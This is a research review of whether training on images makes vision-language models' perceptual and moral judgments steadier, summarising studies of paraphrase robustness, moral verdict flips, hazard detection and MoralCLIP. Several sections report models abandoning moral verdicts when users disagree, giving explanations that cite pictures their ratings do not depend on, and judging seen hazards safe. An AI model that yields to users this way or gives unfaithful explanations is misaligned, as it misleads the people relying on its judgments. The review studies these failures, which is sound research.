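Researchers can test perceptual content using image-text encoders, which are models that match pictures with captions. An encoder turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, and the lists for a matching pair should be close together. In *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, Lee (2025) tested nine of these encoders on 40,000 photographs with five human captions each.

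Lee measured two things. When a caption changes but keeps its meaning, its similarity to the picture should stay the same. When a change makes the caption false, its similarity should fall. Suppose "two brown dogs on a beach" has a similarity of 0.30 to a photograph. If "a photo of two brown dogs on a beach" scores 0.29, the paraphrase error is 0.01. If "two black dogs on a beach" scores 0.25, the encoder has correctly ranked the false caption below the true one. (These scores are invented.) Here are Lee's results for five of the encoders:

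| Encoder | Average paraphrase error | False captions ranked below the original |
|---|---|---|
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 89.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.009 | 87.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 90.8% |
| SigLIP2 base | 0.041 | 64.9% |
| SigLIP base | 0.055 | 47.4% |

Most of the paraphrases only added a phrase such as "in this image". When Lee used more thorough rewrites, EVA02-CLIP's error rose from 0.004 to 0.009. The model also did much better on false objects (95.6%) than on false numbers (76.5%), so even perceptual concepts vary in how robust they are.

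SigLIP's score on false captions is no better than guessing, which is odd for an encoder trained to match pictures with text. Lee suggests that the cause is its training method, which scores each picture-caption pair separately rather than ranking captions against one another. A problem in the test set-up could also explain the score. In Oneata and colleagues' study, a SigLIP image encoder did best at predicting the attributes of objects. If Lee's result is correct, an encoder can hold a lot of information about objects and still handle reworded or false descriptions of them poorly.

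Full vision-language models answer simple perceptual questions fairly consistently when the wording changes. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) asked several models about an object's colour in eight different wordings. In the main set, answers to the reworded questions matched the original answer 93.9% of the time on average, and all eight answers matched in 81.7% of cases. If the changed answers were spread evenly over the cases, all eight would match only about 64% of the time (0.939⁷), so a minority of difficult pictures must account for many of the changes.

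Models are less consistent on harder perceptual questions. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports that when questions about medical images were reworded, GPT-5-mini changed 19.3% of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 22.8%. These were the 500 questions on which models changed their answers most often, so the rates are higher than they would be on ordinary questions. The study also checked whether answers stayed the same with the image removed, because a model that ignores the image can easily give consistent answers.

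All of these systems had trained on images, so the results don't show whether image training made them steadier. The effect probably depends on the kind of training. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found that fine-tuning on worked examples with pictures made answers less consistent when geometry diagrams were altered, while reinforcement learning with pictures made them more consistent.

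### Learning the same fact in several forms

*Multimodal View Training* (Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a matched-pair paraphrase test. The researchers trained copies of a language model on questions and answers about fictional authors. One copy received the questions only as text, while another also received each question as speech and as an image of the printed words. Both copies then answered reworded questions in text. Recall, the share of the correct answer that appears in the reply, was 42.3% for the text-only copy and 57.5% for the best multimodal copy.

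The researchers explain this by dividing what a model learns from an example into content and surface cues. Content, such as where an author was born, still helps when someone rewords the question, while surface cues, such as the exact phrasing, help less. Under their simplifying assumptions, the share of the learning that transfers to a reworded question is

ν = 1 − (1 − ρ)/(1 + Π)

where ρ is the share of the surface cues that survive the rewording, and Π grows as training adds forms with different surface cues. With invented values of ρ = 0.4 and Π = 0.5, 60% of the learning transfers. Three forms with unrelated surface cues would triple Π to 1.5, and 76% would transfer. The only thing the three forms have in common is the content, so the model learns to rely on it more.

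The images contained only printed words, so the benefit did not come from seeing the world. Training on paraphrased text raised recall to 54.6%, almost as high as the best multimodal training did, and combining the two raised it to 73.9%. Image training could therefore make a model steadier simply by presenting the same information in more varied forms. In principle, this could also work for moral content, but only if the pictures conveyed the same moral facts as the text. A photograph of someone reading a diary, for example, does not convey them.

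### Moral verdicts under pressure

In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 vision-language models on pictures of moral situations with accompanying text. Under five kinds of pressure, the models changed an average of 40.3% of their first verdicts. The models ran at a temperature of zero, so chance should explain very little of these changes.

| Kind of pressure | Average flip rate |
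|---|---|
| Steering the start of the model's answer | 62.8% |
| Repeated disagreement from the user | 59.1% |
| Misleading justification in the text | 42.5% |
| Misleading justification written in the picture | 24.7% |
| Approving or disapproving symbols in the picture | 12.5% |

The three text pressures together flipped 54.8% of verdicts and the two visual ones 18.6%. But these were mostly different pressures, and the user had up to five chances to disagree. The gap is much smaller in the fairest comparison, which is between misleading justifications in the text and in the picture. Some of that gap may come from models failing to understand the pictures rather than from better judgment. The oldest model, LLaVA-1.5 7B, changed fewer than 5% of its verdicts when the justification was in the picture, and Liu and colleagues attribute such results to its limited ability to understand images.

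The study also found a flip rate of 41.6% for societal topics such as justice and authority, 39.8% for interpersonal ones such as harm and fairness, and 39.6% for the personal topics, integrity and sanctity. Liu and colleagues suggest that societal judgments are less stable because they depend on abstract norms, while the others involve more concrete harm. That would fit the idea that perception helps most with concrete concepts. However, the gap is only two points, and integrity and sanctity are hardly more concrete than justice.

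Newer and larger models' judgments were not reliably more stable. Liu and colleagues conclude that models probably understand moral concepts poorly, but their results could also arise if, as with refusals, models represent a wrong well and have still learned to go along with the user.

### When a user disagrees

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or principle. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) showed 13 models pictures, asked whether each depicted something morally wrong, and then disagreed with the models' answers without giving new evidence. They used 1,264 photographs from Moralise, which Liu and colleagues also used, and 600 generated images from MM-MoralBench. Open models changed their verdicts 33.5% of the time on Moralise and 42.9% on MM-MoralBench. Proprietary models changed theirs 7.3% and 16.4%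 of the time, respectively.

Some of these figures are misleading. Qwen3-VL-2B flipped on 27% of the photographs and the older Qwen2-VL-2B on 48%, but the newer model flipped less often only because it had called more of the photographs wrong at the start. After the disagreement, both models called almost all of them wrong.

GPT-4o had the lowest reversal rate on the photographs, 2.5%, but this rate counts only switches from one definite verdict to the other. The share of photographs on which GPT-4o gave no definite verdict rose from 22% to 45% after the disagreement.

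The studies also rank two models in opposite orders. In Liu and colleagues' test of repeated disagreement, Qwen3-VL-2B changed about 81% of its verdicts and InternVL3.5-38B changed about 17%. In Rabby and colleagues' test on photographs from the same collection, Qwen3-VL-2B changed 27% and InternVL3.5-38B changed 66%. Rabby and colleagues disagreed with the models only once, and they removed the captions. If changes like these can reverse the order of two models, a single score is weak evidence of how firmly a model holds its moral views.

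Neither study tested the language models that these vision-language models were built from, so neither can show whether image training helped or hurt. For example, LLaVA-1.5 7B changed about 91% of its verdicts under repeated disagreement, but Vicuna 7B, the text-only model it was built from, might have changed more, fewer or the same share.

Being shown a picture could also be responsible, whatever the effect of training. In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) asked the same vision-language models simple factual questions with either a picture or a written description of it, then added a misleading or correcting opinion from the user. GPT-4o changed 12.4% of its answers with pictures and 7.5% with descriptions. For the largest InternVL2 model, the rates were 13.1% and 0.1%. The descriptions stated the correct answer outright, which made them easier to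 rely on. Still, a text-only model would have to judge Liu and colleagues' scenarios from descriptions, so researchers comparing it with its vision-language counterpart should give both models the same descriptions.

### Steadier verdicts without better judgment

Training can also make verdicts more stable without making them better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model on moral dilemmas from classic novels, using only text. The model wrote several arguments about each dilemma, compared them, and received a reward for the ones it judged best. When the researchers reversed the order of the options in difficult dilemmas, the model changed 14.3% of its verdicts before training and 6.6% after.

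The model's judgment did not show a similar improvement. In disputes where the researchers could present either side's account, it agreed with whoever was telling the story in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after. Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The training had mainly taught it to sound decisive, using more words like "must" and fewer like "because". Putting four well-chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, reduced the order effect more than training did, to 2.1%.

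A model's answers can also be stable but uninformative. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to answer paraphrased questions about X-rays consistently. When trained only for consistency, the model learned to give the same answer to every question, so the researchers had to reward accuracy too. Similarly, when Pi and colleagues trained a model to resist misleading users, it also stopped accepting correct objections.

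### A test with text-only twins

A good test would start with several matched pairs, such as Vicuna and LLaVA, or Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. It would ask both models the same text questions at the same temperature, using exact repeats, paraphrases, different narrators and different answer formats. It would also need a third model, trained on the same conversations about pictures but without the pictures, as in Tu and colleagues' study. Here are some possible flip rates, all invented:

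| Questions | Text-only model | Trained with pictures | Trained on the same text without pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual, exact repeats | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Perceptual, paraphrases | 14% | 8% | 13% |
| **Perceptual excess** | **10 points** | **4 points** | **9 points** |
| Moral, exact repeats | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Moral, paraphrases | 12% | 8% | 8% |
| **Moral excess** | **7 points** | **5 points** | **5 points** |

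In this example, pictures made the model much steadier on perceptual questions. The model also became slightly steadier on moral questions, but so did the one that never saw the pictures, so that improvement came from the text. Distinguishing a two-point moral improvement from chance would require roughly 3,000 moral questions, about the number of posts van Nuenen and Sachdeva had. Somewhat fewer might be enough if the models tended to change their answers on the same questions.

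The test should include changes that ought to alter the verdict. If the friend had asked someone to read the diary, a good judge would no longer call it wrong, and a model that still did would be consistent for a bad reason. Lee's false captions serve the same purpose for pictures. To test pressure in the same way, one user could simply disagree, and another could mention that the friend had given permission. Image training would have made the model's judgment more robust if the model kept its verdict with the first user more often than its text-only twin did and still changed it with the second.

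## What happens to a judgment when a picture is shown

This section covers the input effect, which is the effect of showing a picture on one model's answer. Measuring this effect can show whether the model keeps its judgment when the picture is irrelevant and changes it when the picture matters, but not whether training on images improved the model's concepts.

### Rating words beside a photograph

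Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, asked five vision-language models to rate how concrete 2,082 English words are, from 1 to 5. The question was about the word in general, so the picture shown beside it should not change a good rater's answer. The table shows the error of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, under six conditions, measured as the root mean square difference between its ratings and people's. Zero means a perfect match, and large differences count disproportionately.

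| Shown beside the word | Error on abstract words | Error on concrete words |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.765 | 1.136 |
| White image | 0.803 | 1.277 |
| Random noise | 0.782 | 1.188 |
| Photograph retrieved for a different word | 0.924 | 1.375 |
| Photograph retrieved for this word (ImageNet) | 1.069 | 0.821 |
| Photograph retrieved for this word (Wikimedia) | 1.014 | 0.855 |

A simple upward shift in ratings explains most of why photographs seemed to help the model understand concrete words and confuse it about abstract ones. Without a picture, the model on average rated abstract words 0.60 points higher than people did and concrete words 1.01 points lower. Adding an ImageNet photograph retrieved for the word raised its ratings by 0.35 points for abstract words and 0.40 points for concrete words, which moved the abstract ratings further from people's and the concrete ratings closer. The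 photographs did not help the model tell concrete words apart, since the correlation between its ranking of them and people's fell from 0.63 to 0.52.

For example, people rated "nature" 2.92 on average. Qwen2.5-VL rated it 3 when shown a white image or noise, and 5 when shown either photograph. Photographs retrieved for a different word increased the error but did not consistently raise ratings, so the upward shift seems to depend on a picture that plausibly fits the word.

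Gemma 3 and InternVL3 also did worse on abstract words when shown a fitting photograph. Pixtral did somewhat better with a photograph than with no image, but a plain white image had a much larger effect. It lowered Pixtral's ratings of both kinds of word, which cut the error on abstract words from 1.560 to 0.696 and raised it on concrete words from 0.578 to 1.082. LLaVA's ratings barely correlated with people's under any condition, so its results mean little.

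Jiang and colleagues also had 50 people rate 500 words for imagery, or how easily a word calls up a mental image, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person saw half of their words beside a white image and half beside an ImageNet photograph. The photographs raised people's ratings by 0.39 points on average and Qwen2.5-VL's by 1.02. Some rise in ratings is reasonable, because a photograph of a thing makes it easier to picture. But on hard-to-picture words, the photographs also increased people's error from 1.24 to 1.43 and the model's from 1.62 to 2.32.

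People and the model differed most clearly in how they treated photographs that did not fit the word. Three of the researchers judged how well each photograph matched its word. Clear matches raised people's ratings by 0.51 points and the model's by 1.33. Unrelated or misleading photographs raised people's ratings by only 0.05 points but the model's by 0.44. The three researchers agreed only moderately about what counted as a match. The people in the study did not rate concreteness, so this comparison covers only part of the experiment.

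Across five wordings, telling Qwen2.5-VL to ignore the picture reduced its average error with ImageNet photographs by 0.11 points on abstract words but increased it by 0.23 on concrete ones. We would expect this if the instruction partly undid the upward shift.

The study also included Qwen2.5, the text-only counterpart of Qwen2.5-VL, which allows a rough estimate of the effect of training on images. Qwen2.5's error was 0.745 across all words, compared with 0.984 for Qwen2.5-VL without a picture and 0.931 with the more helpful set of photographs. Most of the increase in error was on concrete words, where dual coding theory predicts a benefit from images. As with other matched pairs, differences in fine-tuning may explain the increase.

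### The same dilemma in text and in a picture

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, tested how showing a picture affects a model's moral verdicts. Their benchmark program, the Moral Dilemma Simulation, generates dilemmas and draws each one in the style of a simple video game. It can change one feature at a time, such as how many people would die, whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and whether the decision-maker benefits. The researchers used it to produce 84,240 samples from 23 basic dilemmas.

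Six models answered "yes" or "no" to three versions of each dilemma. The text version was a written description. The image version was a picture that contained both the scene and the written dilemma. In the caption version, each model first described the picture and copied out its text, then judged the dilemma from its own description and copy. The extra detail may explain a change in verdict between the text and caption versions, while a change between the caption and image versions is more likely to come from processing the picture.

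One set of dilemmas varied only the number of lives at stake. In text, Llama-3.2-90B chose to act in about 10% of cases when acting would sacrifice ten people for every one it saved, and in about 60% when acting would save ten for every one it sacrificed. With images, the rate stayed between 30% and 35% at every ratio. The picture therefore made Llama about three times as likely to act at the worst ratio and about half as likely at the best, rather than more or less willing to act overall.

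The researchers ran the models at a temperature of zero, so a rate of 30% means that Llama said yes to about 30% of the dilemmas, not that it was undecided about each one. Some philosophers think it is wrong to push a man off a bridge however many people this would save. Their answers would also form a flat line, but they would refuse nearly every time. Hardly any moral theory recommends sacrificing ten people to save one in 30% of cases.

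Llama showed this large input effect even though, by Meta's account, its language weights stayed frozen when it gained vision.

The other models differed a good deal. Qwen3-VL-8B also became less sensitive to the numbers when given images, while the larger Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash was about as sensitive to the numbers with images as with text. LLaVA-v1.6-34B answered yes about 10% of the time with text and nearly 100% of the time with images, whatever the ratio.

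Pictures also changed how the models responded to intentions and self-interest. Yang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed the log odds of acting. An effect of b multiplies the odds by eᵇ, so −0.42 multiplies them by 0.66 and +0.06 by 1.06.

| Model and feature | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-90B, harm is a means to the goal | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
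| LLaVA-v1.6-34B, decision-maker benefits | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

In text, Llama was less willing to act if doing so involved using someone as a means. With images, this reluctance disappeared. More than a third of the change already appeared with captions, so the picture itself cannot explain all of it.

### Intuition, reading or distraction

Yang and colleagues explain these results with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. They propose that images activate something like intuition in the models, and that this overrides the more careful reasoning the models show in text.

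Only half of the pattern fits this theory. In the version that Joshua Greene and others apply to morality, quick emotional responses make people object to harming someone as a means, and slower reasoning makes them count lives. When the models saw images, they counted lives less carefully, but they also objected less to using someone as a means. Amit and Greene's work on mental images in people would suggest the opposite of the second result.

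A plainer explanation is that the dilemma's text was inside the picture, so the image version added a scene and also required the model to read the dilemma from an image. Yang and colleagues checked the models' reading by asking them to copy out the text. On the dilemmas about numbers, Llama's copies were 98.95% similar to the original. This measure could miss the most important errors, since changing a 10 to a 1 would barely lower the score. But Llama's verdicts in the caption version, which relied on these copies, stayed close to its verdicts in text, so it must usually have copied the numbers correctly.

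The models read text less reliably on the trolley problems with many kinds of characters. Similarity between their copies and the original was 84% for Llama and 67% for GPT-4o-mini, partly because the models sometimes refused to copy the text.

A model may also read the text in an image correctly and still reason badly from it. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) presented mathematics problems as images of their text, and every model tested did worse than with typed text, although they could read the images well. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found a similar gap across seven models and attributed it mainly to a tendency to reason less when text is shown as an image. Yang and colleagues' caption version may have avoided the problem because the model wrote the dilemma out before judging it. Gemini 2.5 Flash can work through a problem before giving a one-word answer, which might explain why it was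 an exception.

*TokenSwap* (2026) replaced some of the words in a question with pictures of what those words named. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points with one picture and by about 20 with more. It fell much less when the pictures showed the printed words instead. If this also holds for moral dilemmas, models may have had more trouble with the drawn characters and objects than with reading the text.

Neither explanation is specific to morality. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) treats interference from irrelevant input as a general problem and tests for it on science questions, exam questions and object recognition. It finds that asking models to reason step by step does not solve the problem.

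LLaVA's switch from almost always "no" to almost always "yes" suggests a simpler explanation, a tendency to answer yes to questions about images. Researchers could check this by rewording the questions so that "no" means acting. To help separate the remaining explanations, they could also test each dilemma as text on a blank background and as typed text beside a picture of the scene. If the numbers had no effect on Llama's answers only when they were part of an image, the likely cause would be difficulty reading them. If typed numbers beside a scene also had no effect, the likely cause would be distraction by the picture.

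### Whether weaker preferences are a loss

In another part of the study, the two groups in each dilemma were the same size but differed in one characteristic. When the dilemmas were presented as text, the models strongly preferred saving humans over animals, young people over old people, and civilians over criminals. They also tended to favour women over men, poor people over rich people, and less educated people over well-educated people. When the dilemmas were presented with images, nearly all these preferences fell towards zero. Yang and colleagues describe this as a degradation of social values.

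It would be strange to regret the loss of some of these preferences. Many people think a life is worth the same whatever the person's sex, income or education, so by their standards a model that stopped favouring women over men would have improved. Others might defend the preference for children because they have more of their lives ahead of them, and very few people would want a model to be indifferent between a person and a sheep.

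Yang and colleagues treat each model's text answers as the upper limit of its reasoning, but those answers may be wrong. Human verdicts on the same dilemmas would be a better standard, at least for measuring agreement with people. Without them, the study shows that the models' judgments changed, but not whether each change was for the worse.

Even so, the models probably did not become more impartial. An impartial judge would ignore sex and income but still consider whether the victim is a person or an animal and how many people would die. Several models became less sensitive to all of these factors, which suggests that they were using less of the information in the dilemma.

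Another analysis in the study seems to point the other way. Yang and colleagues trained a separate program to predict each model's verdicts on trolley problems, then calculated how much each kind of information contributed to the predictions. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the contribution from information about the characters rose from 58% with captions to 95% with images, while the contribution from the number of lives fell from about 22% to less than 5%. The researchers conclude that pictures increase demographic bias, and that this bias comes more from combinations of features than from single features.

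But these shares add up to 100%, so when the number of lives matters less, the characters' share rises even if their effect stays the same. A flexible program can also find combinations of characters that happen to match erratic answers. The researchers did find stronger interactions between characters in the image version, so a real bias towards certain combinations is possible. Testing the same combinations in newly drawn scenes would show whether it is consistent.

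### When a picture should change the verdict

A picture can be a good reason to change a verdict, just as a new fact in a written question can. If a photograph of the friend's diary shows a note on the cover saying "Please read this", reading it is no longer wrong. A model that ignored all pictures would have a flip rate of zero and would get this case wrong.

*Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023) takes its title from its main example, an action that is normally fine but becomes wrong when a picture shows the reader at the wheel. In the study, models struggled to take such visual context into account and often failed to notice when the picture made an action impossible. *EgoNormia* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions about what a person should do next. To make the right answer impossible to find without the context, its creators took the wrong answers from situations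 where those actions would have been appropriate.

A picture can also make an action seem more acceptable. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of accepting an opened bottle of water from an older stranger, which sounds risky in writing. But people rated the action as neutral when they saw a picture of an overheated person and a concerned older adult in a public place in daylight.

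### Comparing actions in the same scene

MM-SCALE has 8,444 computer-generated pictures and 21,977 short descriptions of actions, usually several for each picture. Raters in the United States and Britain, usually three per action, scored how acceptable each action was from 1 to 5. They also said whether the text, the picture or both had most influenced their judgment. The text alone was the main influence for only 18% of the actions.

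Because the actions share a picture, researchers can test whether a model ranks them in the same order as people. Park and colleagues used only pairs whose average human ratings differed by at least one point, and gave half credit for a tie. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 53% and 62%, where guessing gives 50%. One human rater, compared with the other two in the same way, scored 71.8%. The task is therefore hard for people too, but the models score well below them.

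The same models scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on a common ranking measure called NDCG. It divides each action's human rating by a number that grows with the action's position in the model's ranking, adds up the results and compares the total with the best possible total. Such a score sounds excellent, but the measure is very forgiving with short lists. Take three actions that people rated 4, 3 and 2. In the simplest version of the measure, the correct order gives

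4/log₂2 + 3/log₂3 + 2/log₂4 = 6.89

and the exact reverse gives

2/log₂2 + 3/log₂3 + 4/log₂4 = 5.89

so the worst possible ranking still scores 5.89/6.89 = 0.85. Ranking the three actions at random would score 0.93 on average.

The models' individual ratings were not very accurate either. Depending on the model and the prompt, they differed from people's average ratings by 1.2 to 1.6 points. A program that answered 4 every time would be off by only about 0.9 points, judging from how ratings are distributed across the whole dataset.

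The three company models did worst on pairs in which people had judged one action mainly from the picture and the other from the picture and text together. They got 40% to 44% of these right, but the samples were small, so their true accuracy could be above 50%. When both judgments were based on the same kind of evidence, most accuracies were between 55% and 62%. Park and colleagues suggest that models do not distinguish between a picture that decides the judgment by itself and one that changes the meaning of the text.

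### Explanations that mention the picture

Park and colleagues also had the models explain their ratings before giving them. Another language model, GPT-4o, then judged whether each verdict depended on the text, the picture or both. An explanation that described the picture counted as based on it only if the verdict depended on what the description said.

To check the explanations against behaviour, the researchers replaced the picture with a grey patch whenever an explanation seemed to depend on it, then asked for a new rating. The table shows the results for all six models when they explained their answers:

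| Model | Pairs ordered correctly | Picture mattered to people but not to the model's explanation | Rating moved by a point or more without the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 55% | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55% | 64% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL | 62% | 54% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 66% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53% | 79% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 59% | 43% |

The last column covers only explanations that seemed to be based on the picture. Even for these, the rating usually stayed within a point of the original when the researchers removed the picture, so a model can describe a scene in detail and give a verdict that hardly depends on it. When an explanation was based on the text and the researchers replaced the text with a placeholder, the rating moved in 49% to 63% of cases.

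Claude rarely made things up about the pictures. GPT-4o found invented visual evidence behind 0.1% of Claude's verdicts and 5.7% of LLaVA-OneVision's. Yet Claude was also the most likely to leave out the picture when people had relied on it, which suggests that a model can describe a picture accurately without making good use of what it shows.

The figures depend on GPT-4o's judgments of explanations and on human raters' reports of what influenced them, and both can be wrong. GPT-4o agreed with human checkers on 71.5% of explanations, and people do not always know what influenced them. Park and colleagues compared the ratings with earlier labels that other people had given to the same kinds of actions from text alone. The ratings differed from those labels about as often when raters said they had relied on the text as when they said they had relied on the picture. So a model that gives little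 weight to the picture may sometimes be closer to how people judged than the raters' reports suggest. The grey-patch test measures what the models did, but it still relied on GPT-4o to pick out the explanations that seemed to rest on the picture. A grey patch is also an unusual input that could itself affect a rating.

### Seeing a hazard and still missing it

A model might ignore a relevant picture because it misses the important detail, or because it sees the detail but does not use it. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, separated these possibilities with 60 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair differed only in one small region, which changed whether a request was safe. In one pair, the question is "Can I cross now?" and the traffic light is red in only one picture. In others, only one picture shows a crack in a helmet or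 a detergent pod on a child's saucer. The models also answered a simple question about the changed detail, such as whether the light was red.

Three models made 180 attempts in total at these pairs. They answered the simple question correctly for both pictures in 147 attempts, but gave the right safety verdict for both in only 66. They judged an unsafe picture safe 78 times, and in 61 of those cases they had correctly identified the hazard when asked about it directly. Refusals seem to depend even less on pictures, since *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* found that whether a model refuses depends mainly on the text of the request.

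The study also included 57 pairs of questions that shared a picture and differed by one word, such as "Can I stand behind the railing?" and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" at the edge of a cliff. The three models got 110 of 171 pairs right with the picture, 104 with a written caption in its place and 49 with neither, so the picture was at least as useful as the caption. Because these questions were typed, the result gives some support to the idea that Yang and colleagues' models struggled because the dilemma's text was inside the image. But the questions were also much simpler than a moral dilemma.

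To find out where the models lost information about the hazard, the researchers compared their hidden states for the safe and unsafe versions of each pair. Information about the changed region first passed to the text that followed the picture, and then to the final position, where the model produces its answer. When a model missed a hazard it had seen, the first step had mostly failed. The hidden states of the text moved towards "unsafe" only 9% to 20% as far as in pairs that the model judged correctly. When the question was what the picture showed, the corresponding figure was 75% to 85%.

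Strengthening the connection between this text and the most relevant parts of the picture raised the number of correct pairs from 66 to 93 without any new training. It led models to flag 32 of the 59 hazards that they had seen when they wrongly judged both pictures in a pair safe.

The researchers then calculated the average difference between hidden states for safe and unsafe inputs at the final position. Adding this difference to the hidden state for an unsafe input changed the verdict to safe. A difference calculated only from pairs of pictures also changed verdicts on pairs that differed by a word, and vice versa. The researchers also reversed the instructions so that "yes" meant unsafe. Adding the original difference still moved the verdict towards safe in all 65 pairs tested for Qwen2.5-VL and in 45 of 47 for Gemma 3, so it was not just pushing the models towards the word "yes".

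These models therefore seem to use much the same internal distinction between safe and unsafe whether the evidence is a word or part of a picture. They mainly had difficulty applying it to what they saw. The hazards were physical and mostly obvious, so it remains uncertain whether models also use the same representation of betrayal or unfairness for words and pictures. Researchers could adapt the method to test this by editing one detail that changes a moral verdict, such as whether the name on a diary's cover is that of the person reading it or of a friend.

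## Training that ties pictures to values on purpose

Ordinary captions describe a picture but seldom indicate whether what it shows is right or wrong. Developers can supply that information by labelling pictures with moral judgments, or by training a model to group pictures the way people do. This could improve a model's moral concepts even if ordinary image training doesn't, but the improvement might come from the labels rather than the pictures.

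### How MoralCLIP works

CLIP is one of the image-text encoders that Lee tested with reworded captions. During training, it processes many captioned pictures at once and has to match each picture with its own caption. For picture i, the quantity that training minimises is

−log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between picture i and caption j, sᵢᵢ is the similarity to the picture's own caption, and τ is a small constant that magnifies differences. A matching loss does the same for each caption. This is called a contrastive objective because it rewards the right pair only in contrast to the wrong ones. If the picture shows a mugging, a caption about a burglary and one about a picnic are both simply wrong.

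Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025), in *MoralCLIP*, added a second term that takes account of moral similarity. Their labels come from moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each of the five, a picture can show a virtue, a vice or neither. The moral similarity of picture i and caption j depends on how many labels they share:

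mᵢⱼ = 2 × (number of labels in both)/(number of labels in either) − 1

Suppose a photograph of a handshake has the labels "care" and "loyalty", and a caption about a nurse has only "care". They share one label out of two, so m = 2 × ½ − 1 = 0. Identical labels give 1, and no shared labels give −1. The moral loss is the average of (sᵢⱼ/τ − mᵢⱼ)² over pictures and captions that do not belong together, and the total is

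L = (1 − λ) L_CLIP + λ L_moral

where λ sets the weight of the moral term. The best version used λ = 0.4.

With τ set to 0.07, a picture and a caption with identical labels reach their target at a cosine similarity of only 0.07. This probably explains why MoralCLIP's similarities between pictures and text are below 0.1, while CLIP's are mostly between 0.2 and 0.5. Condez and colleagues suggest that the lower figures partly reflect a focus on abstract ethics, but the formula would produce them even without that focus.

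### Where the moral labels came from

The labels started with the Socio-Moral Image Database, a set of 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people had rated. The researchers dropped the ambiguous pictures and trained a classifier on the remaining 2,401. The classifier then labeled 12,599 more pictures from two large public collections, and another model wrote the captions. Each caption inherited its picture's labels, so nobody judged whether the words described anything good or bad.

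A classifier labelled about 84% of the 15,000 training pictures, and people only partly agree with its labels. As a check, twelve people labelled 200 of the pictures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the classifier's agreement with the majority was 0.45 for care, 0.23 for fairness and 0.02 for authority. The people did not agree with each other very well either (0.42 for care and 0.18 for fairness). Condez and colleagues conclude that the classifier captures genuine moral patterns, which is plausible for care but hard to accept for authority.

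### Results with and without labels

To test the encoders, the researchers took one item at a time and ranked all the others by similarity to it. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is higher when items with the same moral label as the first come near the top. As a control, they trained CLIP on the same pictures and captions without the labels, to separate the effect of the labels from that of the pictures and captions themselves.

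| Encoder | Picture to picture | Text to text | Picture to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 42.1 | 38.7 | 39.8 |
| CLIP trained on the same pictures, no labels | 42.4 | 41.0 | 41.3 |
| CLIP with pictures and captions swapped between items with matching labels | 53.8 | 46.3 | 50.8 |
| MoralCLIP | 71.7 | 61.8 | 64.4 |

Morally charged pictures without labels account for only 0.3 of the 29.6 points that MoralCLIP gained over CLIP on pictures. The labels still shaped what the third version learned, because Condez and colleagues used them to decide which pictures and captions to swap. They nevertheless describe that version as learning moral structure implicitly, because its training had no moral term.

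The text-to-text scores are the most relevant to this report's question because they compare captions only with other captions. MoralCLIP's text encoder grouped morally similar captions better than CLIP's did. However, it was trained on captions with moral labels, so it might have improved just as much without the pictures.

### New pictures or new kinds of scene

The test pictures were new to the encoders, but they came from the same database as some of the training pictures and were labelled with the same five foundations. The test also measured exactly what the moral term had trained the encoder to do. The result therefore shows that MoralCLIP can extend its labels to similar pictures, but not whether it would recognise a wrong that the labels cover poorly, such as an invasion of privacy.

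Some examples suggest a degree of abstraction in MoralCLIP. Given a black-and-white photograph of a handshake, CLIP retrieved other black-and-white photographs, while MoralCLIP retrieved pictures of a person with a dog, people working together and two people talking. But the researchers selected these examples, and a model could find the same pictures by learning which scenes look friendly. Even after training, the encoder separated virtue, vice and neutral pictures only weakly, scoring 0.107 on a scale from −1 to 1.

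A stricter test would train the encoder without any pictures labelled for one moral foundation, such as fairness, and then check whether it groups fair and unfair scenes correctly. If it succeeded, the moral training would have taught it something beyond the categories it was given. MoralCLIP is also just an encoder, so it can measure how similar two scenes are but cannot judge either one.

### Threatening pictures with neutral questions

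If pictures can convey values, a model might learn caution from them without moral labels. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by training vision-language models on threatening pictures. They had GPT-4o-mini turn abstracts of AI safety papers into prompts for an image generator, with words such as "ominous" and "menacing". They paired each of the 700 resulting pictures with six neutral questions, such as "What does this image show?" The 4,200 answers described the scenes and contained no warnings or refusals.

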